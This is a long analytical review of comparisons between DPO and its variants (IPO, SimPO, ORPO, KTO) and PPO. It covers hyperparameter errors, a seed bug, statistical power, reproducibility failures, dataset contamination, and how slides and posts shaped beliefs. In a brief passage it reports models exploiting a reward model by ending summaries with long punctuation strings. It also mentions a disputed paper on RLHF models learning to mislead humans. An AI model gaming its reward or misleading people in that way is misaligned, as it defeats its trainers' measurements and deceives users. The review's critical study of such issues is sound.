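Li compared methods under the same settings in about 240 training runs, which cost roughly $700 in total. The models were the chat versions of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Li trained them on GSM8K's 7,473 practice problems, using preference pairs built from the models' own attempts, and tested them mainly on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems.

In the largest experiment, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each of 20 losses, including DPO. ORPO came first with an average accuracy of 53.9%, DPO scored 49.8% and SimPO came last at 38.2%. Eleven variants averaged above DPO, but none of their gains passed the significance threshold adjusted for 19 comparisons. SimPO's deficit of 11.5 points did. Li concluded that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO and that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one point.

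The SimPO result is the easiest to discount. Li writes that each variant ran at its published default settings, but the appendix lists a beta of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues used betas of 2.0 and 2.5, and later 10, with margins smaller than beta. Li's ratio of margin to beta is 5, about ten times what they recommended.

With that ratio, a pair meets the margin only when the chosen response's average log-probability per token is 5 higher than the rejected one's, which makes a typical token about 150 times as probable. Hardly any pair will reach that point, so the updates stay strong throughout training. As the difference in average log-probability grows from 0 to 1, the update's strength falls only from 0.62 to 0.60 of its maximum. With a beta of 2 and a margin of 1, it would fall from 0.73 to 0.27. SimPO also has no reference model to limit how far the trained model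 drifts from its starting point. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for math on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the best beta was 20, or 200 times Li's.

The other 19 results have a different problem, a fault in the training code that kept the training data in the same order when the seed changed. For 12 of the losses in the 20-loss experiment, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss. Five identical runs provide no more information about training noise than one. Yet Li reports a spread in accuracy for all 20 losses. The spread for DPO is 2.3 points, though earlier DPO runs at this size had given exactly 51.18% for three different seeds. It isn't clear where the spread comes from, which makes the p-values hard to interpret.

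After fixing the fault, Li retrained only five methods at this size, with three seeds each:

| Method | Average accuracy | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 | 53.9 | 55.2 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 52.0 | 52.5 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 48.9 | 53.2 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 48.2 | 49.6 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 36.9 | 41.1 |

Li reads this table as confirming the earlier rankings, and the order is the same. But it also gives some evidence that IPO beats DPO. All three IPO runs beat all three DPO runs, by 3.2 points on average, and a t-test on the six results gives a p-value of about 0.01. The difference would remain significant after correcting for the three variants in the table, but not after correcting for 19 variants. The result applies only to these settings, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found DPO slightly ahead of IPO on math after tuning both.

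SFT ranked first among the offline methods at this size, which helps to explain ORPO's ranking. GSM8K comes with worked solutions for SFT to imitate, and ORPO, which has a built-in SFT term, scored almost the same as SFT alone. DPOP, in second place, is a version of DPO that adds a penalty when the chosen response's probability falls. A loss that stays close to SFT may be a good choice when SFT works this well. In the chat experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, however, the same SFT term limited ORPO's performance.

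### Did SimPO go from last to first?

Li claims that the ranking of methods reverses with model size. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first with 85.8%, ahead of DPO at 83.9%. Li therefore argues that results from small models are a poor guide to larger ones.

The reversal depends on how the tests are graded. Under Li's main scores, which are strict, an answer counts only if it appears in the required format. Li also reports lenient scores, for which the grading program looks for the answer elsewhere in the response.

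| Method, 7B | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

With lenient grading, DPO comes first and SimPO fourth of five. SimPO scored lower under lenient grading than under strict grading, which can happen when a model gives the right answer in the right format and then writes other numbers. Li acknowledges that format explains part of the reversal. Even under strict grading, SimPO's lead over DPO is only 1.4 standard errors if we treat the test problems as unpaired, and each figure effectively comes from a single training run.

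Format distorts the results for the 3-billion-parameter model even more. Before training, it scored 10.7% on math under strict grading and 62.9% under lenient grading. SFT raised the strict score to 18.0% but lowered the lenient score to 44.3%, and DPO and SimPO lowered the lenient score further, to 42.9% and 40.6%.

Training also differed by model size. Li updated all the weights of the smaller models but trained the 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small sets of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. To check whether LoRA could explain the reversal, Li used it on the 3-billion-parameter model, where it made little difference. This suggests that LoRA did not cause the reversal but does not rule it out, because the strict scores at 3 billion parameters mostly reflect format and Li did not have the hardware to train all the weights of the largest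 model.

At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of the five methods that Li compared were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.5 points apart on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The MATH gap is smaller than the standard error of a single score. The methods' averages on three tests of general reasoning were also within half a point of each other. Training on grade-school math problems barely affected these other scores, so they could not have been much use for comparing the losses.

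These results are hard to reconcile with Li's estimate that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one point. After the seed fix, DPO, IPO and KTO differed by 3.2 points at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, the four preference methods differed by 5.6 points under strict grading and 4.0 under lenient grading. The study does show that someone who swaps DPO's loss for another at the same settings has no good reason to expect an improvement, and may seriously harm performance if the new loss needs very different settings.

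### ORPO's changing rank

DPO came out clearly ahead in a smaller comparison. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) used each correct step from GSM8K's worked solutions as a chosen response, and made the rejected response by replacing the digits in that step with random ones. They then trained Falcon2, an open 11-billion-parameter model, on these pairs. DPO scored 58.9% on GSM8K, IPO 56.4%, ORPO 55.4%, KTO 54.6% and SFT alone 55.4%.

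Lahlou and colleagues tuned some methods more than others, though they describe their tuning as extensive. They tuned the optimizer, learning rate, beta and number of passes for DPO. For IPO and KTO they tuned beta and kept DPO's learning rate. For ORPO they tried three learning rates, $10^{-8}$, $8\times10^{-8}$ and $8\times10^{-6}$, and the lowest worked best. Such a low rate barely changes a model, and ORPO's score is within one test problem of SFT's. The comparison therefore shows only that this search found no useful setting for ORPO, which is weaker than showing that DPO is better. They also chose settings by accuracy on the test problems themselves, which favors whichever method has the largest search.

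ORPO's results across the three studies look like this:

| Study | Model and task | Tuning | Form of ORPO | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | Each method tuned | Odds term after SFT | 7th of 8 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, chat | Each method tuned | Odds term after SFT | 1st of 8 overall |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B, math | Each method tuned | Odds term after SFT | 3rd of 8 |
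| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 14B, math | Each method tuned | Odds term after SFT | 2nd of 8 |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, math | Shared settings | With SFT term | 1st of 20 |
| Lahlou and colleagues | Falcon2 11B, math | Uneven search | With SFT term | 3rd of 4 |

A paper could cite the second or fifth row as proof that ORPO is the best method, or the first as proof that it is among the worst. Several of these ranks depend on tiny differences. In the summarization test, ORPO came seventh with a win rate of 90.2%, 2.4 points below first place. With 500 test prompts, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. On Qwen 2.5 14B, ORPO trailed DPO by 0.01 points. The name ORPO also refers to two different losses. The version that ranked first for chat lacks the SFT term that was supposed to make ORPO a one-stage method.

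### KTO and the missing SFT stage

Gorbatovski and colleagues did not include KTO, which scores responses one at a time, among the eight methods they tuned. KTO did well in *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024), which compared it with DPO, IPO and CPO on Mistral 7B. All four methods used a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. After SFT, KTO scored 34.7% on GSM8K, against 31.3% for IPO, 30.6% for DPO and 27.9% for CPO.

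Saeidi and colleagues conclude that KTO was consistently the best of the four methods, but not all their MT-Bench results support this. After SFT, DPO scored 6.75 and KTO 6.65. When they started from a finished chat model instead, IPO scored 7.60, while DPO and KTO tied at 7.51. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so these gaps are too small to mean much. Lahlou and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that DPO still outperforms its variants, which is nearly the opposite of its stated conclusion.

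A much larger difference appeared when Saeidi and colleagues skipped SFT and trained the base model directly on preferences:

| Method | MT-Bench after SFT | MT-Bench without SFT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.75 | 4.92 |
| IPO | 6.18 | 3.11 |
| KTO | 6.65 | 6.10 |
| CPO | 6.40 | 6.06 |

Without SFT first, DPO lost 1.8 points and IPO lost 3.1, while KTO and CPO lost little. CPO's loss function includes an SFT term, which probably explains its result. KTO's has none, so its small drop is more interesting. Each result comes from a single run at shared settings, and tuning might have reduced DPO's drop, but a gap of more than a point is harder to dismiss than a gap of a tenth. The finding matters mainly to people who want to avoid SFT, since DPO still had the highest score in the table when SFT came first.

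### How the loss compares with the data

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) measured how much the algorithm matters compared with the other parts of training. Ivison, Wang and colleagues started from their own 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model after SFT, changed one part of the training at a time, and averaged the results of 11 tests grouped into six categories, from factual knowledge to coding.

| Training | Average score | Gain over the row above |
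|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 56.8 | |
| DPO on HH-RLHF, a large set of human judgments | 58.1 | 1.3 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 2.9 |
| PPO on UltraFeedback | 62.2 | 1.2 |

Replacing HH-RLHF with UltraFeedback, a better dataset with less than half as many pairs, gave more than twice the gain of replacing DPO with PPO. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across the 14 datasets tested. Three of the datasets left the model worse than SFT alone, and three more improved it by only a tenth of a point.

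PPO did better on all five datasets that the team used for both algorithms, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. The average hides larger differences in specific areas, as PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. PPO also takes more compute to run.

UltraFeedback includes an overall rating for each response and separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness. In one of the team's smaller experiments, choosing the preferred response by the average of the separate ratings instead of the overall rating raised DPO's score from 60.3 to 61.0. This 0.7-point gain equals PPO's average lead, and it required no new data or change to the algorithm.

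### Which differences survive

The best-supported difference between losses is that those comparing responses in pairs do better at 7 billion parameters and above. This held for two model families on chat tests, for a third on math, and in experiments that changed nothing else. However, all of this evidence comes from one team, and Li's 20-loss experiment did not show the same pattern. Cal-DPO and KTO averaged slightly higher than DPO there, while APO averaged slightly lower. Li's experiment is only weak evidence against the advantage because it used a small model and shared settings, but an independent test with larger models would be valuable.

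Running SFT as a separate stage also makes a large difference, at least for ORPO on chat tests and for DPO and IPO on MT-Bench. Whether to drop the reference model is less settled. SimPO and ORPO did well without one in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* cites a comparison in which ordinary DPO consistently beat two versions without a reference model.

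No stable ranking has emerged among DPO, IPO, SimPO and tuned two-stage ORPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the other methods did no better than DPO after tuning, but their results don't rule out modest advantages. For example, SimPO beat DPO by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard with Llama 8B, but the uncertainty is too large to tell whether that lead is real.

The same caution applies to Li's finding of no significant winner. Even if we accept the reported spreads as accurate, the 95% confidence interval for ORPO's lead over DPO runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. A variant called Hinge had almost exactly the same average as DPO, but the interval for the difference runs from about -3.3 to 3.5, so Hinge could be several points better or worse.

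Five seeds are far too few to detect a one-point difference 80% of the time, although Li states that they are enough. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is typical of Li's figures, a true one-point advantage would pass the corrected threshold only about 1% of the time. A four-point advantage would pass about a quarter of the time, and an advantage of about seven points would pass 80% of the time. A five-seed comparison would therefore usually miss real improvements of the size most variant papers report.

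To show that two methods perform equally well, a researcher has to decide how small a difference is negligible and then do enough runs to rule out a larger one. With the same 2-point standard deviation, narrowing each interval to one point either way would take about 31 seeds per method. For 20 losses at 1.5 billion parameters, that is 620 runs, or roughly $560 of training at the rates Li reports. The result would apply only to one small model, one math test and one choice of settings.

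## Which results could not be reproduced, and why?

A result may not have been reproduced for several reasons. The code may not do what the paper describes, or it may give different numbers when someone else runs it. The result may hold only for the original model and data. Or nobody may have tried to reproduce it. The work on DPO and its variants has examples of all four, along with some results that other teams did reproduce.

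### Two versions of IPO

Azar and colleagues introduced IPO with toy problems in which each response was a single choice. A language model's response has many tokens, so a programmer must decide whether to add up the tokens' log-probabilities or average them. The toy experiments could not show which was right, because the sum and the average of one number are the same. In *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), a team at the AI company Cohere that included Azar, point out that the IPO paper did not discuss the question either.

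Hugging Face added IPO to its TRL library as an option in the DPO training code, announcing it in the release notes *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss*. IPO's loss initially used sums, as DPO's does. In early 2024 Hugging Face switched IPO to averages. It reported in the notes for version 0.7.11, *DPO important fixes*, that the correction led to "consistent results".

The pair from the earlier worked example shows how much this changes. The chosen response has 20 tokens and a log-ratio of +2, and the rejected one has 25 tokens and a log-ratio of -2.

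| | Summed | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 2 | 0.10 |
| Rejected response | -2 | -0.08 |
| Gap | 4 | 0.18 |
| Target at beta 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| Loss | 1.0 | 23.2 |

The change in where training stops matters more than the larger loss. The pair is already four-fifths of the way to its target with sums, but with averages, a typical token of the chosen response would have to gain about 150 times as much probability as a typical token of the rejected one. Hardly any pair will reach that target, so training keeps widening the gap between the two responses.

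The error affected Hugging Face's own experiments. In *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, the team tried betas of 0.01 and 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. With sums, IPO's target is 5 at a beta of 0.1 and only 0.56 at 0.9, so at nine of the ten settings the loss would have held the model close to its starting point. By March 2024, the comparison favored IPO with the Zephyr model but not with OpenHermes, according to *RLHF and alternatives* (2024) by Argilla, which makes software for curating training data. Neither Argilla nor the release notes give IPO's scores before the fix, so it isn't clear how much the error changed the ranking.

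It is also debatable whether the first version was wrong. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation attributes the averaging to the IPO paper. But the paper's formula uses the probability of the whole response, which implies a sum, and Li still gave the summed form in 2026. Two papers can therefore report "IPO" results for models trained with different losses.

Tuning beta removes much of the difference. Grinsztajn and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to summarize Reddit posts with both forms of IPO, trying five betas for each. The best beta was 0.01 for the summed form and 0.3 for the averaged form, and the two ended training with similar rewards. A beta tuned for one form can be a very poor choice for the other.

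TRL also includes openly simplified versions of some methods. SPPO (self-play preference optimization) trains a model on comparisons among its own responses, using estimates of how likely each response is to win. Hugging Face documents that TRL's version replaces these estimates with 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, so a poor result from it would not refute the original method.

### Same model, different scores

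SimPO's developers released their Llama 3 models with the first version of Llama 3's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. They later warned that an updated tokenizer, when used with a popular program for running models, occasionally put two start-of-text tokens at the beginning of a prompt instead of one. This could change test scores even with the same model weights, though the developers did not say by how much. They advised users to keep the old tokenizer for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

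If a team tests two models with the same tokenizer, the extra token may affect both about equally. Comparing a new model with a score copied from the SimPO paper is riskier, because the new model may be the only one that received the extra token.

Copying scores can also introduce errors. On its page for Notus, a model similar to Zephyr, Argilla listed an MT-Bench score of 6.29 for the largest Tülu 2 model trained with DPO, but the Tülu 2 team had reported 7.89. Argilla also listed Zephyr's accuracy on GSM8K as 12.74%, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues reported 40.0% after applying DPO to Zephyr's SFT model. They trained their own DPO version and may have used different prompts or grading. The 27-point difference is twice the gain they reported for KTO over DPO on this test.

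Users who notice a discrepancy often can't isolate the cause. In *TRL/Original DPO*, a log of training runs, one user found that the original DPO code worked much better than TRL's. But the user had run TRL at lower numerical precision and with LoRA, so the library may not have caused the difference.

### Five seeds, one result

Because of the seed fault in Li's study, runs with different seeds usually gave identical results. PyTorch, the software library behind most of this research, has a component called DistributedSampler that shuffles training examples and divides them among processors. It has its own seed, which stays at 0 unless the programmer passes in another. Li's framework did not pass one in, so every run shuffled the examples the same way, and every run also started from the same pretrained weights. The error was in Li's own code, though Li describes it as a hidden bug in PyTorch.

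Before Li fixed the fault, three DPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters all got the same score, which was higher than any of the three scores after the fix. At 3 billion parameters, two corrected DPO runs scored 16.45% and 12.43%. Li reports their standard deviation as 2.0 points, but the usual sample formula gives 2.8.

Li suspects that the same fault affects other studies but does not name any. If runs with different seeds finish with exactly the same training loss, they are almost certainly the same run. Readers can easily check for this, but only when a paper reports each run separately.

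### Test questions in the training data

Late in 2023, after Mistral AI reported a case of contamination, researchers began checking other datasets for test questions. Nathan Lambert (natolambert) reported in *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA* that UltraFeedback contained prompts from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Zephyr had been trained on the dataset, and Lambert thought this had probably inflated its score. A moderator of the leaderboard where Lambert posted asked for a list of affected models, then closed the discussion after it became inactive.

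Argilla had trained Notus with Zephyr's recipe and a different version of UltraFeedback. It had published TruthfulQA scores of 57.45 for Zephyr and 54.37 for Notus, and now warned that both were probably inaccurate. The Allen Institute for AI and Argilla each released a cleaned dataset, but models trained on the old one remained available. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, the user YodelJudo asked the developers of one such model whether its score was affected and whether they would retrain it.

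Contamination distorts comparisons most when the models were trained on different data, because a model that saw the contaminated prompts has an advantage over one that didn't. Comparing two losses is safer when both models were trained on the same contaminated prompts, though one loss might still lead to more memorization than the other.

Argilla also found that some responses in UltraFeedback had the highest possible overall score, 10, despite a strongly negative written critique. It identified about 2,000 suspect examples. For Notus, the company ignored the overall score and used the average of four separate ratings, which changed the chosen response in about half of the pairs. Yet Notus scored about the same as Zephyr, with 7.30 against 7.34 on MT-Bench and 91.4% against 90.6% on the original AlpacaEval. Either many of the replaced responses were about as good as the new ones, or these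 tests could not detect the improvement.

### What held up in other hands

Zephyr's recipe for DPO is among the best-reproduced results of the period. The Tülu 2 team reused its settings successfully, and Argilla reported that the recipe "worked out-of-the-box" for Notus. However, all three projects used UltraFeedback, and the Interconnects post *Do we need RL for RLHF?* raised the possibility that this dataset happened to suit DPO.

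SimPO again outperformed DPO in a later comparison, but by a smaller margin. Its lead on Arena-Hard fell from 7.5 points with Llama 3 8B to 2.5 when Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, mostly because DPO scored higher. The base models differed, so this was not an exact replication, but a smaller lead is what we would expect if the original DPO baseline had been somewhat weak.

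Length normalization, the part of SimPO that explained most of its gain in one set-up, has independent support. When Grinsztajn and colleagues added it to DPO and IPO, the models earned higher rewards for summaries of a given length. The team left the last quarter of training out of this comparison because the models had begun to exploit the reward model by ending summaries with long strings of punctuation, a problem that was worse with length normalization.

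Two other teams got better results from ORPO when they included a separate SFT stage, although skipping that stage is ORPO's main selling point. KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO on GSM8K was not reproduced in two other set-ups. KTO trailed DPO in Lahlou and colleagues' study and was only slightly ahead in Li's corrected runs. Both studies trained on math data, whereas the original trained on general chat, so they show that KTO's advantage does not hold in general. They don't show that the original measurement was wrong.

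There is less evidence on self-play. Li included SPPO in the 20-loss experiment, where its training loss climbed to 84, a sign that training had gone badly wrong. Its average accuracy was still 52.6%, higher than DPO's 49.8%. Because training was so unstable, the result neither confirms nor refutes the published claims for SPPO.

### Why failures seldom reach print

A failed reproduction takes a lot of work and earns little credit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that reviewers who don't care about the original paper see little value in a refutation, while those with ties to it may oppose publication. Large machine learning conferences also have no editorial board to issue corrections or force retractions. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher found that a new optimizer had beaten a poorly tuned baseline but reported this only on Twitter because he or she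 believed the field would not value a paper about it.

Much of this evidence is anecdotal, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and some of it comes from disputes in which they took part. But they also give an example from RLHF that is easy to verify. Researchers often sample $n$ responses and keep the one with the highest reward. To measure how far this moves a model from its starting point, an influential OpenAI paper from 2020 gave the KL divergence as

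$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Other researchers used the formula to study how models exploit reward models, but the formula gives only an upper bound, which is sometimes loose. If a model always writes the same response, the true divergence after choosing the best of 128 is zero, but the formula gives 3.86. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no one who had checked whether the correct value would change the earlier findings.

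Informal criticism often ends without a clear verdict. In the LessWrong discussion *is the evidence in language models learn to mislead humans*, a commenter says that an attempt to reproduce a widely cited safety paper about RLHF revealed bugs in the set-up. According to the commenter, the paper's first author defended the set-up as deliberate, saying the study was meant to create a flawed model for research. The commenter replied that the paper had presented its conditions as natural, and that researchers who cited it had understood it that way.

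### A conference track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that major conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Submissions would need strong evidence that a central claim, method or assumption of an earlier paper is flawed. That paper's authors could respond during review, and the conference would link the critique to the paper. The track would also accept critiques of results that reproduce but rest on unrealistic assumptions.

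One objection to the track is that conferences already publish important refutations and have given awards to some. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that such papers have a harder time in review. The track could also attract petty or hostile submissions, which they hope to prevent with strict standards and a right of reply. Refutations can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a team that attacked a proposed security defense, then found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims.

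The proposed track would accept reproducibility studies, but its name and criteria favor papers that overturn something. A careful confirmation of SimPO's lead would be less likely to be accepted than a failure to reproduce it, which could bias the record in the opposite direction. The track would also have missed several of the problems described above, because they arose in shared software and data rather than in a particular paper's claims.

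NeurIPS, one of the conferences the proposal addresses, published it in its 2025 position paper track. The panel *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem* discussed it along with two other papers. Neither the publication nor the discussion commits a conference to creating the proposed track.

Coding agents may do more to reduce the number of unchecked results. In 2026, Hugging Face and the research platform AlphaXiv invited people to use agents to reproduce the main claims of every paper at ICML, another leading conference. According to their guide, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, agents should attempt a reproduction even for papers without released code, run a substantial experiment for each claim where feasible, and publish their scripts and logs. They may also replace a closed model with a similar open one if that model is not the paper's contribution. For a paper on preference optimization,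 this could mean using a different judge, which can change the scores.

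## How did slides, posts and private talk shape what people believed?

Researchers learned about DPO from papers, but also from arguments on X (formerly Twitter), newsletters, project pages, lecture slides and conversations with people at other labs. These other sources were often months ahead of the papers. They were also close to what later comparisons found on one important point, that the early variants differed little from DPO. But they usually included conclusions without the details needed to check them.

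### The dispute of late 2023

The success of Zephyr and Tülu 2 started a public argument about whether preference training still needed reinforcement learning. Lambert's dated list of the main posts appeared in Interconnects in early December 2023.

| Date | Who | What they posted |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November | Raj Ammanabrolu, a professor with long experience of RLHF | A claim that DPO is "not well suited to initial RLHF training on real data" |
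| 24 November | Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors | A one-page note on changes to DPO that address the concerns in the IPO paper |
| 27 November | Rafael Rafailov, another of the inventors | A long thread on how DPO works and which experiments the field still needed |
| 29 November | Sasha Rush, a language researcher | A question about whether PPO is "inherently necessary" for modern RLHF |
| 1 December, about 4 p.m. | Lambert | A recorded talk on the dispute |
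| 1 December, about 9 p.m. | Archit Sharma, another of the inventors | Win rates for DPO, IPO and conservative DPO |
| 2 December | Mitchell | New results on the length of the trained models' responses |

Ammanabrolu objected that DPO, as an offline method, involves no exploration and no reward. Rafailov replied cautiously, asking for open experiments before anyone declared one approach better.

Sharma's post is the most interesting in hindsight. It compared three methods on Anthropic's set of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, and Lambert summarized the result as "all pretty similar". The result was public before the KTO, ORPO and SimPO papers came out in 2024. If even IPO, which had a careful theoretical argument behind it, made little difference in an early practical test, there was reason to expect modest gains from the next change to the loss.

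Sharma's comparison was still only weak evidence. Lambert's list gives no model size, settings or number of prompts for it, and "similar" can mean either that the methods are equal or that the test could not detect a difference. The result for IPO also depends on whether the code summed or averaged log-probabilities. Sharma, as one of DPO's inventors, had some interest in showing that DPO did not need the repair. Later studies that tuned both DPO and IPO found that neither consistently beat the other, so the post was broadly right.

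Mitchell's results the next day showed responses getting shorter with training, contrary to what people thought they knew. Lambert advised trying all the methods and saving checkpoints often, but called most of the evidence inconclusive and expected a clear answer to take at least another six months. *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the Allen Institute's comparison of the two algorithms, came out in June 2024.

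Anyone reconstructing the dispute now depends heavily on this list. The person who compiled it took part in the dispute, had just trained a successful DPO model, and admitted to probably missing some posts.

### Slides that ran ahead of the paper

On 21 May 2024, Lambert lectured in Stanford's course on natural language processing. The slides, *Life after DPO* (2024), include results from the then unpublished *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, with the footnote "Presented data not final". One takeaway was "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why". Students heard this about a month before they could read how the team had trained and tested the models.

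The preview matched the finished paper fairly well, in which PPO came out ahead on average. Lambert also showed two disappointing results. A larger reward model improved performance on some difficult tasks, such as reasoning, while other scores fell, and adding more prompts helped on only some of the coding and reasoning tests. However, the bullet points on the switch to PPO list gains in factuality and chat but omit truthfulness, where the paper found PPO worse.

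Another, less reliable slide says there are "still plenty of models" showing that PPO and other reinforcement learning methods outperform DPO, citing Nvidia's SteerLM work and Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model from a Berkeley group. In December, Lambert had explained in Interconnects why neither example settled the question. Nvidia had used a high learning rate for DPO. The Starling team had seen no significant improvement from DPO in a preliminary experiment, but its starting model had already gone through another kind of offline preference training, which may have left DPO little to add. The team had also found that reinforcement learning gave only "comparably strong" results, and only with the best settings.

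None of these caveats is on the slide. Lambert may well have mentioned them aloud, but someone who finds the slides online sees only the claim. He described the same evidence twice within six months, and the shorter version was more confident.

Footnotes can also go out of date. In July, Lambert reused the PPO results in another talk, *Fine-tuning a "good" model with PPO* (2024). The slides still described the data as not final and the paper as "appearing soon", although it had been out for about a month. Readers could not tell from the slides whether the numbers had changed.

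Tunstall and Beeching give more practical advice in their Hugging Face slides. Besides the low learning rate, they recommend the Adam optimizer over RMSProp and a cosine learning-rate schedule over a linear one. They also suggest that LoRA keeps the model from changing too much. The slides include no data to support these tips, but they point to notebooks and training code readers can run.

The most influential tip was to use a learning rate of about $5\times10^{-7}$. Mahadik and colleagues later found that the best rate for chat on the larger Qwen3 models was close to this. It was too low for the smallest models and for the tests with fixed scoring rules. The tip was good advice for the most common use, but it came with no indication of where it would stop working.

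Slides also gave an impression of steady progress. Tunstall and Beeching, under the heading "Going beyond DPO", described IPO as preventing overfitting and KTO as removing the need for preference pairs. These were the inventors' reasons for the methods, and the slide had no results. Lambert listed seven variants under "Continuing to improve DPO", including IPO and conservative DPO, which Sharma had found performed about as well as DPO. The same slide listed better data first among the field's needs, because most experiments used only three preference datasets.

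### Advice on a project page

The suggestion to use a beta of about 10 for SimPO reached the public through the project's GitHub page, where Meng and colleagues attribute it to "researchers from Meta". The page does not name the researchers or describe an experiment, so readers cannot tell which model or data the advice came from.

The team used a beta of 10 for its improved Llama 3 model, but it made other changes at the same time, so the effect of beta alone is unknown. Gorbatovski and colleagues' best betas for SimPO were 1.0 for chat and 20 for math, so someone who took 10 as a general recommendation would have used ten times the best value for chat and half the best value for math.

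The page also says that adding an SFT term to SimPO's loss sometimes helps, and cites another GitHub project for the first evidence. This changes the method itself, and other teams presented changes of this kind as new variants with their own papers.

The page is better than a paper in one respect, because it lists every model the team evaluated for the first version, including the DPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO baselines, so anyone can download and retest them. But public advice doesn't always reach the people who need it. Li's 2026 comparison of 20 losses, for example, still used a beta of only 0.1 for SimPO.

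### "Well more than 5%"

Private conversations are harder to assess. In a mid-2024 Interconnects post, Lambert said he had heard in many off-the-record conversations that PPO could outperform DPO by "well more than 5% on average". The Allen Institute publicly reported a PPO lead of 1.2 points with the UltraFeedback data and 0.7 points on average over five datasets.

The two figures may not conflict, because nobody specified what the 5% referred to. A 5% relative improvement on DPO's average score of 61.0 would be about 3 points, and the measured 1.2 points is 2%. The choice of tests matters even more, as Lambert pointed out. The public figure is an average over categories that include factual knowledge, which preference training hardly affects. With six equally weighted categories, a 7-point gain in chat alone would raise the average by only 1.2 points, so a lab that mostly tested chat could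 honestly report the larger number.

The training may have differed too. Large companies had more human preference data and more experience with PPO than academic groups did. According to Lambert, some prominent people in the field thought that the open-source tools for large-scale RLHF were "largely broken". If they were right, the public PPO result would be too low. The companies could just as easily have spent years on PPO and a few days on DPO, which would make the private figure too high. If several people repeated a number they had all heard from the same team, their reports should not be counted as separate measurements.

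Despite these problems, the private claims were useful because they led to public experiments with results that others could examine. Lambert said *Unpacking DPO and PPO* aimed to find out whether PPO could work "as well as industry says it does". The team also tried two ideas it had heard repeatedly, a bigger reward model and more reasoning prompts, but could not get reliable improvements from either.

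They also influenced how people interpreted those results. The stated aims of Lambert's July talk include matching the performance of PPO at closed labs and working out "what open models are doing wrong". In this framing, the private figure is the target and the smaller public gain is a shortfall to explain. That may be correct, but the evidence fit equally well with the private figure being inflated or measured on different tests.

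Other beliefs of the time had similarly little evidence behind them. In the same Interconnects post, Lambert wrote that everyone was recommending some form of online DPO, but that it had not yet produced meaningfully better models. Lambert also disclosed that early attempts to use PPO with base models other than Llama 2 had been less successful, which was relevant to anyone deciding whether to switch to PPO.

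### From an opinion to a summary

Lambert's 2026 course slides, *Lecture 6*, say flatly, without citing a source, "The algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data." Lambert had made more limited versions of this claim in Interconnects. In December 2023, Lambert wrote that the minor changes people were making to DPO were "less important than data and experiments". This was a judgment from experience, because no broad comparison existed yet. By mid-2024, Lambert was writing that variants usually differ less than popular datasets do, and called this an "in-between-the-lines" finding of *Unpacking DPO and PPO*.

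The evidence for the part about data is good. In both the Allen Institute's *Unpacking DPO and PPO* and the SimPO experiments, better data or labels helped more than a change of algorithm. But *Unpacking DPO and PPO* did not test the variants against one another. It also compared 14 datasets, several of them poor, but only two algorithms, and the gap between the best and worst of 14 options tends to be wider than the gap between two.

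The claim about base models has less direct support. Lambert noted in 2024 that the new PPO models, built on Llama 2, looked weak beside Llama 3 models, including some trained with DPO. That comparison changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the base model's effect, though few would dispute that a much better base model matters more than the choice of loss.

The summary's accuracy depends on what "algorithm" means. It fits most of the comparisons made on equal terms if the word covers only DPO and its close variants. If the word covers every training method, the summary is hard to reconcile with a later slide in the same lecture, where Lambert describes DPO as a path to a good model "but not to the best model". The summary also leaves out tuning, which had a large effect in the Qwen3 experiments.

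### Do posts change which papers people read?

Several studies have measured whether posts bring papers more attention, usually by counting citations, but none has measured how posts affected belief in specific DPO variants.

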